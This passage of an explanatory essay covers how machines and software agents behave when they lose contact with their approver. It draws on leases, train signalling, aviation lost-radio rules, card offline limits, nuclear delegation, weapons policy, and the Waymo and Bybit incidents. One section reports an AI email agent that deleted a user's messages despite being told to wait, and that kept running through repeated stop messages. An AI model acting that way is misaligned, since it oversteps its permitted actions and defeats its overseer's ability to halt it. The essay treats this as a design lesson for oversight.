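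The new wording doesn't specify where the car should stop, so a company could argue that a car standing still in a traffic lane complies. Whether stopping there reduces the risk of a crash depends on the traffic behind the car. The Chinese standard, as Sun describes it, refers to the car's position, so that argument would be harder to make.

The Californian definitions do not clearly cover loss of communication. A vehicle performs its fallback after a relevant system failure or when it leaves its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. A system failure is defined as a malfunction in the driving system or another vehicle system, so a server crash does not count. However, a company could make a working connection one of the conditions of the operational design domain. Losing the connection would then take the car outside that domain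 and trigger the fallback.

Losing the connection matters more when a remote driver is controlling the car than when a remote assistant is advising it, because a car that is only receiving advice should still be able to drive itself to a safe stopping place.

Other Californian requirements depend on communication. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order and respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A company with a staffed telephone line could still respond to calls if its fleet were offline, but it couldn't direct the cars away from a fire. Emergency crews would then need another way to move them, such as the manual override systems that the rules also require companies to make accessible.

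California also requires manufacturers to report certain system failures to the DMV, according to Inside Global Tech. If cloud service failures count, these reports could give regulators the kind of information that Baidu has not made public.

### Short outages, long outages and the end of a service

A stop that is safe for a minute may not be safe for a day. This applies to other devices as well as cars, and could include an electric door lock that needs permission from the seller's server each time someone wants to open the door.

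During a short outage, the owner can wait outside and try again. The lock could also keep working through most short outages by accepting a permission that the server issued a few minutes earlier. During an outage of several hours, waiting outside may be dangerous, especially in winter, so the owner needs a way in that doesn't use the server, such as a metal key.

If the company closes, a lock that treats missing permission as refusal will stay shut permanently, because nobody will send permission again. The owner needs a way to replace the approver, for example by connecting the lock to another company's server or one at home. The manufacturer has to build in that option before it closes, because a lock that accepts new software only from the original company can't be changed afterward.

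The invoice agent needs similar arrangements. If the approval service is down for ten minutes, the agent can try again. If it is down for two days, the manager may need to approve urgent payments by signing in at the bank. If the provider goes out of business, the company has to appoint another approval service and transfer control of the gate to it. That transfer needs strong protection because a thief could otherwise pretend the old provider had closed and offer a replacement.

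A machine often can't tell at first how long an outage will last, but it can respond in stages. A driverless car might drive normally for the first few seconds without a signal, then avoid journeys that could need remote help, and finally pull over. The timing can depend on where the car is, because a car in a tunnel should usually drive out before it stops.

### Stopping a software task halfway

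A software agent that stops won't cause a collision, but it may leave its work in a condition that nobody would have chosen. Earlier examples treated the $5,000 payment as a single action. In practice the agent may have to do four things:

1. Lock the invoice record, so that nobody else pays the same bill.
2. Move $5,000 from the company's savings account to the account it uses for bills.
3. Send the $5,000 to the supplier.
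4. Mark the invoice as paid and release the lock.

Suppose the gate requires a permission for each step, and the connection to the approval service fails partway through.

| Last completed step | Result of stopping there | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the invoice | Nobody can pay the bill | Release the lock |
| Move the money between accounts | The money is in the wrong account | Move it back, or leave it there during a short outage |
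| Pay the supplier | The books still show an unpaid bill | Finish the paperwork |

Stopping after the payment does the most harm. The manager has lost nothing by paying the supplier, but if the lock is later released, a colleague may see an invoice that still appears unpaid and pay it again. Finishing the task or never starting it would be safer.

The lock can cause trouble too, because engineers often make locks expire so that a stopped program can't block everyone else indefinitely. Suppose the agent locks the invoice and then pauses for an hour. The lock expires, and a colleague takes a new one and pays the bill. The agent then resumes where it left off and pays again. To prevent this, the system can give each lock a higher number than the one before, and the payment service can refuse any request whose lock number is lower than the highest it has received.

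Stopping partway through a larger task can cause more problems. Suppose an agent is moving the records of 10,000 suppliers from an old database to a new one and loses permission after 6,000. If it deleted each old record after copying it, neither database is complete, and staff can't use either one to pay all their suppliers. Restoring the old database from a backup might also erase changes people made since the move began.

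### Preparing, undoing and compensating

Designers can avoid many of these half-finished states with a *staged commit*. The agent first does everything that has no outside effect, then asks permission for the step that puts the change into effect. For the database, it copies all 10,000 records, checks the copy and leaves the old database in use. If the connection fails at this stage, the agent can stop and staff can keep working. After approval, the agent makes one small change that directs everyone to the new database, but it must first copy any edits staff made in the meantime.

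An agent paying an invoice can check the supplier's account, prepare the payment and draft the bookkeeping entry before it asks the manager for approval. The approval should cover both the payment and the bookkeeping, so that if the connection fails after the money leaves, the agent already has permission to mark the invoice as paid.

If the work stays inside one database, the agent can often use a *rollback*, which undoes all the changes in an unfinished group. The database keeps the changes provisional until the program commits them. If the program stops first, the database can discard them automatically, so nobody has to decide how to repair each record.

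Rollback becomes harder when two systems have to change together. Suppose the company keeps its invoices in one database and its account balances in another. In a standard procedure called *two-phase commit*, a program called the coordinator first asks both databases to prepare the change. Each one saves the change, locks the affected records and replies that it is ready. If both are ready, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to cancel.

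If the coordinator disappears after a database has replied that it is ready, that database can't safely commit or cancel on its own. The other database may have failed to prepare, or the coordinator may already have told it to commit. The waiting database therefore has to keep its records locked until it learns the decision. This keeps the books consistent, but nobody can change those records in the meantime, so a long outage can stop the company from paying its bills even though every database has worked correctly.

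The agent can't roll back a payment that has reached the supplier's bank. It can only take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the first. For example, it might ask the supplier to return the $5,000 or deduct it from the next bill. Compensation can fail if the supplier refuses or has gone bankrupt. It also leaves traces that rollback doesn't, such as bank fees and emails to the supplier.

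A compensating action may itself need permission. If the agent moves $5,000 out of the savings account and then loses its connection, a gate that blocks all transfers will also block moving the money back. The manager can avoid this by approving the return transfer together with the original one, limited to the same amount and the same two accounts. If the designer allows no such advance approval, the agent has to stop wherever it is when the connection fails.

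An agent can reduce the need for repairs by doing its steps in the right order. It should do the reversible steps first, then the one irreversible step, and then only steps it can finish without further permission. For example, it should move money between the company's own accounts before making a payment and update the books afterward. If a task needs several irreversible steps, such as paying two suppliers whose goods are useless without each other, the agent should get approval for all of them before it starts the first.

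This also affects what a stop button should do. If the manager presses it just after the payment has gone out, halting the program instantly may leave the books wrong. It would usually be better to block new payments at once and let the agent finish recording the old one. An instant halt makes more sense if the manager suspects a thief controls the agent, since the remaining steps could be part of the theft.

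### When stopping is a safe state

Stopping is a safe response to a lost connection if the following conditions hold:

- **Waiting does not add danger.** This has to be true for everyone the machine affects, including the drivers behind a stopped car, and for as long as the outage could plausibly last.
- **The machine can reach the stopping place by itself.** A car that needs a remote command to leave the fast lane doesn't have a usable fallback when the link is down.
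- **Nothing important is half done.** The agent has finished each group of linked steps, undone it, or left it in a condition that both people and programs can recognize as incomplete.
- **Many machines can stop together.** There must be enough roadside space for the cars and enough staff to recover them, or enough people to pay urgent bills by hand.
- **Someone can end the stop without the missing approver.** This may be a recovery driver with a manual override, or a manager who can sign in at the bank.

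An unpaid invoice usually meets all five conditions before the agent sends money. A robotaxi parked in a side street can also meet them if its passengers can get out safely and a crew can reach it. On an elevated ring road with traffic on both sides, the robotaxi meets none of the conditions about its position and has to keep moving until it finds a better place to stop.

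## What authority can be granted before the link fails?

The approver has to grant permission for a fallback, such as driving off an elevated road, before the link fails. This has an unavoidable weakness, because if the approver withdraws permission after the link has failed, the vehicle can't receive the withdrawal.

No rule can guarantee both that a cut-off agent never acts on withdrawn permission and that it always continues when its permission still stands. Suppose the manager lets the invoice agent pay a list of regular suppliers for the rest of the day, and the agent loses its connection at noon. At 12:05 the manager learns that a thief has altered the list and sends a message withdrawing the permission, but it never arrives. The agent can't tell this apart from an afternoon when nothing has changed, so any rule it follows must produce the same behaviour in both cases. A rule that keeps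 it paying would send money to the thief if the list had been altered, while a rule that stops it would leave honest suppliers unpaid if nothing had changed.

A more capable agent would face the same problem. It could estimate how likely a withdrawal was, but it would sometimes be wrong. Requiring the agent to acknowledge withdrawals helps the manager rather than the agent. If no acknowledgement comes back, the manager knows the message may have been lost and can phone the bank instead.

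### The trade-off between consistency and availability

Database designers face a version of this problem when they keep copies of the same data on several computers. In 2000, Eric Brewer conjectured that such a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability if the network can lose messages. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

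*Consistency* here means that the copies behave like a single one, so anyone who reads a value after a change has finished gets the new value or a later one. *Availability* means that every working computer eventually answers every request. The proof divides the computers into two groups and assumes that all messages between them are lost. Someone changes the value in the first group, and availability requires that change to finish. Someone then reads the value in the second group, which must also answer. The second group has no way to detect the change, so it returns the old value and breaks consistency.

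The manager's permission can be treated as a stored value, "allowed" or "withdrawn", which the manager sets and the gate reads before each payment. A gate that fails closed acts as if the value were "withdrawn" whenever it is cut off. That is sometimes wrong too, but it delays a payment instead of sending one to a thief. Both errors count as inconsistency under the theorem, but a designer can choose the less harmful one.

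Gilbert and Lynch also proved that the trade-off remains when the computers' clocks run at the same rate and each message either arrives within a known time or is lost. But clocks allow a compromise. A computer that has waited long enough for a reply can conclude that a message was lost, so it can give correct answers while the network works and risk outdated ones only during a failure. Without clocks, it can't guarantee even that, because it can't tell a lost message from a slow one.

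Gilbert and Lynch describe a weaker guarantee that limits how long outdated data can persist once the connection returns. That limit would come too late for an agent that is cut off all day and keeps paying the thief. A lease sets a limit that takes effect during the outage.

### How a lease limits the damage

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. In its example, a workstation receives a program file with a 10-second lease. If it needs the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without contacting the server. After 10 seconds, it must check with the server. Before a new version is installed, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and if one can't be reached, it waits until that lease expires.

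The invoice agent could hold a 60-second lease on its authority to pay and renew it every 20 seconds. Suppose its clock and the approver's can differ by up to 2 seconds. Three consequences follow:

- **Withdrawn authority lasts at most 62 seconds.** In the worst case, the link fails and the manager withdraws permission just after a renewal. The agent then has 60 seconds left by its own clock, plus up to 2 seconds of clock error.
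- **The agent survives outages of less than about 40 seconds.** If the link fails just before a renewal, the current lease is already 20 seconds old and has 40 seconds left. The agent must keep trying to renew so that it succeeds as soon as the link returns.
- **Any outage much longer than 60 seconds stops the agent.** Between about 40 and 60 seconds, the result depends on when in the cycle the link failed.

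The approver should put the expiry time in the lease. If the agent instead counts 60 seconds from when the message arrives, any delay on the link extends its authority. Gray and Cheriton have the holder shorten the lease to allow for message delays and clock error. For instance, an agent that stops after 58 seconds stays within the approver's 60-second limit even if its clock is off by 2 seconds.

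Longer leases let an agent work through longer outages, but they also let it keep using authority for longer after it has been withdrawn. The table assumes the same 2-second clock error and an agent that renews its lease after a third of the term (approximately, for the shortest lease).

| Lease | Renewal interval | Longest use after withdrawal | Outage it always survives | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
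| 10 s | 3 s | 12 s | About 7 s | 1,200 |
| 60 s | 20 s | 62 s | About 40 s | 180 |
| 10 min | 200 s | 602 s | About 400 s | 18 |

The approver can avoid even the 62 seconds of unauthorized use by treating the withdrawal as effective only after the agent agrees or the lease expires. Gray and Cheriton's server does this, which is why a failed link doesn't make its data inconsistent. Whoever wants to make the change has to wait, though. A manager who wants to reassign the supplier budget to another agent can wait until the first agent has stopped, but waiting doesn't help if a thief has already altered the supplier list.

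Leases also depend on reasonably accurate clocks. If the agent's clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, the agent may keep acting after the lease has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only make leases expire early and require extra renewals. A server restart can cause a similar problem, because the server may lose its record of the leases it granted. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the server to store the longest term it has granted and, after restarting, wait that long before allowing any changes.

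### Why a stop message is not enough

Unlike a lease, which expires on its own, a stop message works only if it arrives. Gray and Cheriton found this weakness in a version of the Andrew file system, which relied on the server to notify computers when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a computer, it allowed the change anyway, and that computer could continue using the old file. Checks every ten minutes limited how long this could last.

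An attacker who wants the agent to continue only has to block the stop message. Blocking lease renewals, however, soon stops the agent, so leases are vulnerable to anyone who wants to halt it, such as a competitor jamming a fleet of delivery robots. The two methods work best together, because a stop message acts quickly while the link is up, and expiry ends the authority if the message doesn't get through.

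A stop message can also fail even if it arrives. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the AI agent OpenClaw to help manage email. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until told, according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting messages from Yue's real one.

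Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue repeatedly tries to stop the agent by chat while it runs further commands. One command was meant to discard everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and had to run to the agent's computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when Yue killed all the processes on the machine.

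It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reported more than 200, while Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox. The command in the screenshot would have spared recent and listed messages, so "entire" may be an exaggeration. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the likely cause is that the large inbox triggered *context compaction*, in which the program condenses earlier material to make room for more. The instruction to wait was apparently lost when this happened.

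These reports rest on Yue's posts and screenshots but are specific enough to identify the design fault. The link seems to have worked, since the messages appeared in the same chat as the agent's commands, but nothing outside the agent forced it to obey them. A lease would have helped only if something other than the agent enforced it, such as a mail service that rejected deletions after the agent's credential expired. Even then, an agent that deletes five emails a second could remove 310 in 62 seconds, so the service would also need to limit the number of deletions.

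### Trains: authority up to a point on the track

Railways use limits on both place and time. In Level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a trackside control system sends each train a *movement authority* by radio, which lets it travel up to a stated point on the track, within speed limits. The onboard computer calculates when the train must brake to stop before that point and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

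If the radio fails, the train can still use the authority it has. Suppose it is travelling at 160 km/h and has authority for another 6 kilometres. If it receives no further messages, it must stop by the end of those 6 kilometres. Meanwhile, the signalling system keeps other trains off that stretch.

ETCS also has time limits. A movement authority can include timers for particular sections of track. If the train hasn't reached a set point before a timer runs out, the onboard computer moves the end of the authority back to the start of that section. A separate contact timer measures how long the train has gone without a valid new message. Each railway chooses the limit and the response, which can be emergency braking, ordinary braking or no reaction. If the limit were 40 seconds, the train in the example would start braking about 1.8 kilometres after its last valid message, well before reaching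 the end of its authority.

By default, the specification sets an unlimited contact time and no reaction, so a railway that wants the timer to stop trains has to configure it. To avoid needless stops, the railway can also send trains advance notice of areas without radio coverage, where the contact timer doesn't apply.

A controller who wants to shorten an authority can ask the train to accept a nearer stopping point. The train accepts if it can stop there with normal braking, and the signalling system must not release the track beyond that point until the train accepts. This resembles Gray and Cheriton's rule that the server must wait for the leaseholder's agreement or the end of the lease.

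The remaining risk is a danger that other trains don't cause. If a landslide blocks the track 4 kilometres ahead just after the radio fails, the controller can't warn the train, and its authority still covers the blocked section. A shorter contact timer reduces this risk but makes trains stop more often for brief radio faults, sometimes in tunnels or on bridges. (False stop signals are a different problem, because the link then carries an order that nobody should have sent.)

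### Aircraft and drones: a plan both sides know

An aircraft can't stop and wait in the air, so rules for radio failure have to authorize the pilot to continue. Under section 91.185 of the US federal aviation regulations, a pilot who can fly by sight should continue that way and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot follows the route in the last clearance from air traffic control. If that clearance didn't assign a route, the pilot uses the one that controllers said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan.

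The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the one controllers said to expect, and the minimum safe altitude for each part of the route. The rule needs the minimum because an assigned altitude that was safe over a valley may be too low over the next mountain range.

The rules also cover pilots who are waiting for clearance. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to circle at a waypoint and expect further clearance at 10:20. If the radio fails at 10:05, the pilot continues to circle until 10:20, then leaves to begin the approach. The controller has effectively granted permission in advance, with a start time. The pilot can also set the aircraft's transponder to code 7600 to let controllers know that the radio has failed.

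This works because controllers know the same rules and can keep other traffic away from the aircraft's expected path. The authority ends when the aircraft lands or the pilot regains contact. The pilot may still depart from the rules in an emergency, such as a storm blocking the route, which makes the scheme safer for the pilot but less predictable for everyone else.

A drone that loses its control link has no pilot aboard to make such an exception, so it follows a plan stored before or during the flight. A small drone typically waits a few seconds, climbs to a preset height, returns to its take-off point and lands. A larger one may fly to a waiting area where the operator can try to reconnect, then continue to an agreed landing site. In the United States, transponder code 7400 identifies an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link.

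A lost-link plan limits the drone to a route, a height and a sequence of manoeuvres, and the drone's fuel or battery limits how long it can fly. Some plans include *flight termination*, a deliberate end to the flight over an area where falling wreckage should do little harm. The drone's authority to follow the plan ends when the operator regains control or the flight is over. But a plan can become out of date during an ordinary flight. The drone may have taken off from a boat that has since moved, or flown to a place where a hill stands between it and home.

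The plan may also assume that equipment works when it doesn't. In April 2006, a US border patrol Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control to another console and unintentionally shut off the engine's fuel. The crew then cut the control link so the aircraft would climb and follow its lost-link plan. Without engine power, it kept descending until it hit the ground.

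### Payment cards: a limit on how much can go wrong

If a shop's card terminal can't reach the customer's bank, a chip card that follows the international EMV standard can allow some purchases under rules the bank stored on the chip. The terminal has a *floor limit*, an amount above which it should seek the bank's approval. The card may also have two limits on how many purchases in a row it can allow offline.

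Suppose those limits are three and five. After three offline purchases, the terminal has to try to contact the bank, but it may approve a fourth or fifth if it can't get through. After five, it must refuse any purchase while it is still offline. The card can reset the count when the terminal reaches the bank. If each offline purchase is capped at $50, a thief can spend at most $250 before a purchase requires contact with the bank.

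That limit matters because an offline terminal can't learn that the owner has reported the card stolen. The two-case argument applies here too, and the bank accepts a small loss so that honest customers can still buy food during an outage. But with a million cards in circulation, a limit of $250 per card allows up to $250 million in offline purchases, some of them by customers without enough money. Fraud on that scale is unlikely, but the limit on each card doesn't prevent it.

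Sometimes the terminal can reach the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, while the customer's bank is down or too slow. The network can then use *stand-in processing* to answer on the bank's behalf. The bank sets the rules in advance, for example a maximum for each purchase, a daily total, and lower limits for types of shop where fraud is common. The network also checks its list of blocked cards, then sends the bank a record of what it approved.

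Stand-in approval ends when the bank responds again or the customer reaches a limit. It is safer than approval by an offline terminal because the network can track purchases across shops and refuse a blocked card. But the network may not have the customer's current balance, and a card the bank has just blocked may not be on the network's list yet. The bank accepts these risks when it sets the limits.

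### Nuclear weapons: authority if the leader is out of reach

Nuclear command presents the same choice with far higher stakes. If only a national leader can authorize retaliation, an enemy might prevent it by killing the leader or destroying the communication system. Delegating the authority in advance removes the incentive for such an attack, but someone could then use nuclear weapons after a communication fault, even if the leader would have refused.

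Declassified records show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain senior US commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a successor. The authority was limited by who held it, what the enemy had done and whether anyone could reach the president. It would no longer apply if the president became reachable or revoked it, though the commanders would have to receive the revocation.

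The kind of response also needed a limit. Declassified records describe plans for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack on the United States, even if the attack was conventional and came from only one country. In 1968, President Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

Each new British prime minister handwrites instructions, called *letters of last resort*, to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, and each submarine keeps its letter in a safe. The commander should open it only if an attack has destroyed the British government and killed or cut off both the prime minister and any designated deputy. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

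The letter's authority ends with the prime minister's term, after which officials destroy it unopened. The greatest risk is that the commander might mistake a loss of communication for the destruction of the country, so the commander needs evidence beyond silence. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it, since a fault in the submarine's receivers could block both official messages and the radio. Britain also requires more than one person aboard to take part in a launch, but this doesn't help them determine whether the government still exists.

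### Weapons that lose communication

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, addressed lost links explicitly in 2012 and less directly in 2023. It covers both *semi-autonomous* weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and *autonomous* weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, during "degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack targets that an authorized person had not already selected. An armed drone could therefore finish an attack on a tank that an authorized person had selected before the link failed, but it couldn't choose another tank.

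The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, omits that sentence, but other provisions keep some of its effect. The 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. It exempts such a weapon from a special review by senior officials only if no operating mode is intended to make it autonomous. A drone designed to choose new targets whenever it lost contact would have such a mode, so it would generally need that review or another exemption.

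| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule for lost communications | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't stay within the limits | End the attack or seek human input before continuing | End the attack or obtain operator input before continuing |

The limits on time and area also apply to autonomous weapons. If a weapon with no link can't complete its attack within them, it has to end the attack because it can't obtain new input. But the directive does not require a weapon to stop merely because its link has failed, so an autonomous weapon still within its approved limits could continue.

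The 2023 directive lists communications degradation among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). It requires designers to minimize the likelihood and consequences of failures, but specifies that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That rules out a general policy of failing closed. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy has never required a "human in the loop" (a person who approves each attack).

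These provisions may change. In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. A clear rule for lost communications would make one part of that judgment easier to test, because inspectors could cut the link and see whether the weapon selected a new target.

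### Limits on time, place, amount and kind of action

All these schemes limit what a machine or person may do without contact, but they use different combinations of limits.

| Scheme | Time | Place | Amount | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS train | Section and contact timers | End of the movement authority | Speed limits | Travel along the assigned track |
| Aircraft without a radio | Expected clearance time | Route and altitude rules | Set in practice by fuel | Continue, approach and land |
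| Drone without a link | Waiting time, then battery or fuel | Stored route and landing site | One flight | Return, wait, land or terminate the flight |
| Offline chip card | Expiry date | Usually none | Value and number of purchases | Card purchases |
| Letters of last resort | The prime minister's term | Not public | Not public | The option in the letter |
| Weapon under the 2023 directive | Approved timeframe | Approved area | Selected targets, if semi-autonomous | Attack within the operator's intentions |

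The right combination of limits depends on how the action causes harm. A time limit works for a car that becomes more dangerous the longer it drives with a fault. It does little against software that can empty an account in two seconds, so that software needs a spending limit. A spending limit won't prevent a single payment to a banned supplier, so the manager also has to restrict the kind of payment. For the invoice agent, an offline permission might allow payments for 30 minutes after contact is lost, only to existing accounts of approved suppliers, with no payment above $500 and no more than $2,000 in total. The $5,000 invoice would still wait for the manager.

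The gate must be able to check every limit without the link. It can easily check a time limit or a cap on the number of payments, but not a limit that depends on the company's current bank balance. A drone may be unable to check its position, because someone who jams the control link may also jam satellite navigation. A boundary on the map then gives little protection unless the drone has another way to work out where it is.

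The gate also has to keep its counts when it restarts. If a restart resets the total to zero, an agent with a $2,000 limit can spend another $2,000 each time. A lease timer has to survive restarts too, because an agent that restarts its 60-second timer whenever its software crashes could extend its authority indefinitely.

Several agents can't safely share one offline limit. If ten agents share a $10,000 limit and all lose contact, each still sees $10,000 unspent, so together they could spend $100,000. The manager can prevent this by giving each agent its own $1,000 limit before the outage. But then one agent may run out while another has money it doesn't need and can't transfer until the link returns.

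When the link returns, the gate should check for withdrawals of authority before accepting a renewal or releasing another action. Otherwise, the agent could make one more payment to the thief while the manager's 12:05 message is still in the queue. The agent should then report what it did offline, so that the approver can correct the balance and set new limits based on what the agent has already spent.

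## What if the approver is mistaken, deceived or compromised?

An answer can arrive on time and still be wrong. Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay the $5,000, the gate receives a yes, and the money goes to a thief. The manager may have made a mistake or believed a false screen, an impostor may have sent the yes, or the thief may control the manager's phone.

The usual protection for an answer is a *digital signature*. The manager's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the exact record of the payment. The gate holds a matching public key, which can check such codes but can't make them. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this record, but not that the manager read it, understood it or judged it correctly.

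| What goes wrong | Is the signature valid? | Safeguards that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the manager sees a changed bank account and overlooks it | Yes | The gate checks the facts itself |
| Deception: the screen shows the usual account, but the payment goes to another | Yes | An independent display of the exact payment |
| Forgery: someone else sends the yes | No | Signed messages that work once and expire soon |
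| Compromise: a thief controls the manager's phone, or the manager is helping the thief | Yes | Limits on each approver, delays, new keys, a second approver |

Only the forgery leaves an invalid signature. The other three leave the same log entry, recording that the manager approved the payment.

### An honest mistake in Austin

Just before 8 AM on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a dry road in clear daylight. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way on an undivided road, stopped as Texas law requires.

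Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car had sent a factual question, but the answer "no" worked as permission to go, because the possibility of active signals was apparently all that kept it from going. People who design approval systems tend to think of "no" as the safe answer, which it wasn't in this case.

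The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. If the picture was blurred or several seconds old, the agent was partly misled and not simply careless. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection supplied outdated information. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain the answer, because the arms were still out when the car moved off, but a frozen image could explain it.

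The board is also examining a similar event from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

### What the car could have checked

The Austin incident is relevant to the assurances, described earlier, that robotaxis reject bad advice. Aurora (2026), Waymo and the other companies gave Senator Markey these assurances in February and March 2026. Waymo wrote to him five weeks after the incident but did not mention it. Markey had asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part, and Waymo declined to answer publicly, citing confidentiality.

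The assurances are easier to believe for a suggested path than for a fact the car requests because its own evidence is uncertain. Even so, the Austin car could have given that evidence some weight. Suppose a car estimates from its cameras a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and remote agents answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "no" for 18 of them. For the other 100 buses, agents correctly answer "no" 98 times. Of the 116 "no" answers, 18 are wrong, so a car that always acted on a "no" would pass a loading bus about 16% of the times it got that answer.

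If the cameras had put the chance at only 50%, the same agents would be wrong in 2% of their "no" answers. One "no" can therefore be enough when the camera evidence is inconclusive, but it is far from enough when that evidence strongly suggests the signals are on. If the agent's answer conflicts with the cameras, the car can stay where it is and ask again, or wait until the bus leaves. The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, but both may well be wrong if they rely on the same poor image.

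The car's own judgement also has to be sound if it is to catch an agent's mistake, and Waymo's software had a known problem with school buses. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles because the software could drive past a stopped bus after first slowing or stopping. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

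A rule about time and place would not depend on either judgement, because a car can follow it without recognizing a bus or asking anyone. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars could obey the law, and that Waymo refused. But buses also collect children far from any school, so this rule might not have covered the stop on 12 January.

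Waymo's other safeguards apply to its staff. Its letter states that the company withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which protects later requests if somebody notices the mistake. Waymo also measures agents on both correctness and handling time, and an agent trying to reduce handling time may look less carefully at the lights on a bus.

### A false picture: the Bybit theft

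On 21 February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The money was in a *cold wallet*, whose keys are kept offline for safety, and at least three authorized people had to sign each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what the signers saw. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the screen showed what looked like a routine transfer to the intended destination. By approving it, the signers authorized a different transaction.

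The false display came from Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. Bybit said in a statement that the attackers had obtained a Safe developer's credentials, and it blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea. Bybit had an interest in blaming someone else, but the security firm Sygnia, which Bybit had hired, also traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no compromise of Bybit's, and Safe confirmed this, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

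Most of the protections a gate offers worked as intended. The signers had the right to approve, their signatures were genuine, and the wallet carried out exactly what they had signed. Tying each approval to an exact payee and amount would not have helped, because the signatures would have been tied to the thieves' transaction. Requiring several people to sign did not help either, since the same false display could mislead all of them.

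The signers lacked a second view of the transaction on a system the attackers had not altered. Trail of Bits, an outside security firm, judges in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that they probably relied on a single interface. It recommends that signers decode each transaction on a separate, secure computer and compare the result with what appears on the *hardware wallet*, the small device that holds a signer's key.

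### Showing the approver the real action

For the invoice, the manager's phone should derive the payee and amount from the record it is about to sign. If it shows a summary from the agent or the payment software instead, whoever controls that software also controls what the manager sees. The phone should also run different software from the system that sent the request. A second screen doesn't provide an independent check if both screens get their text from the same supplier's server.

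The display has to be readable too. Trail of Bits advises signers to compare the two transaction hashes byte by byte, but a typical hash is 64 characters long, and a tired person may compare only the first and last few. Even a complete match shows only that both devices hold the same record, which could be the thieves' version. The manager needs to see "$5,000 to account 4471 at this bank", with a warning if the company has never paid that account before.

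Another method is to make the manager supply a detail instead of reading one. The manager could look up the supplier's account number in a paper contract and type the last four digits, which the gate would compare with the payment. This protects against a screen that shows false details only at the moment of approval, but it takes longer and fails if a thief changed the account number in the manager's files months ago.

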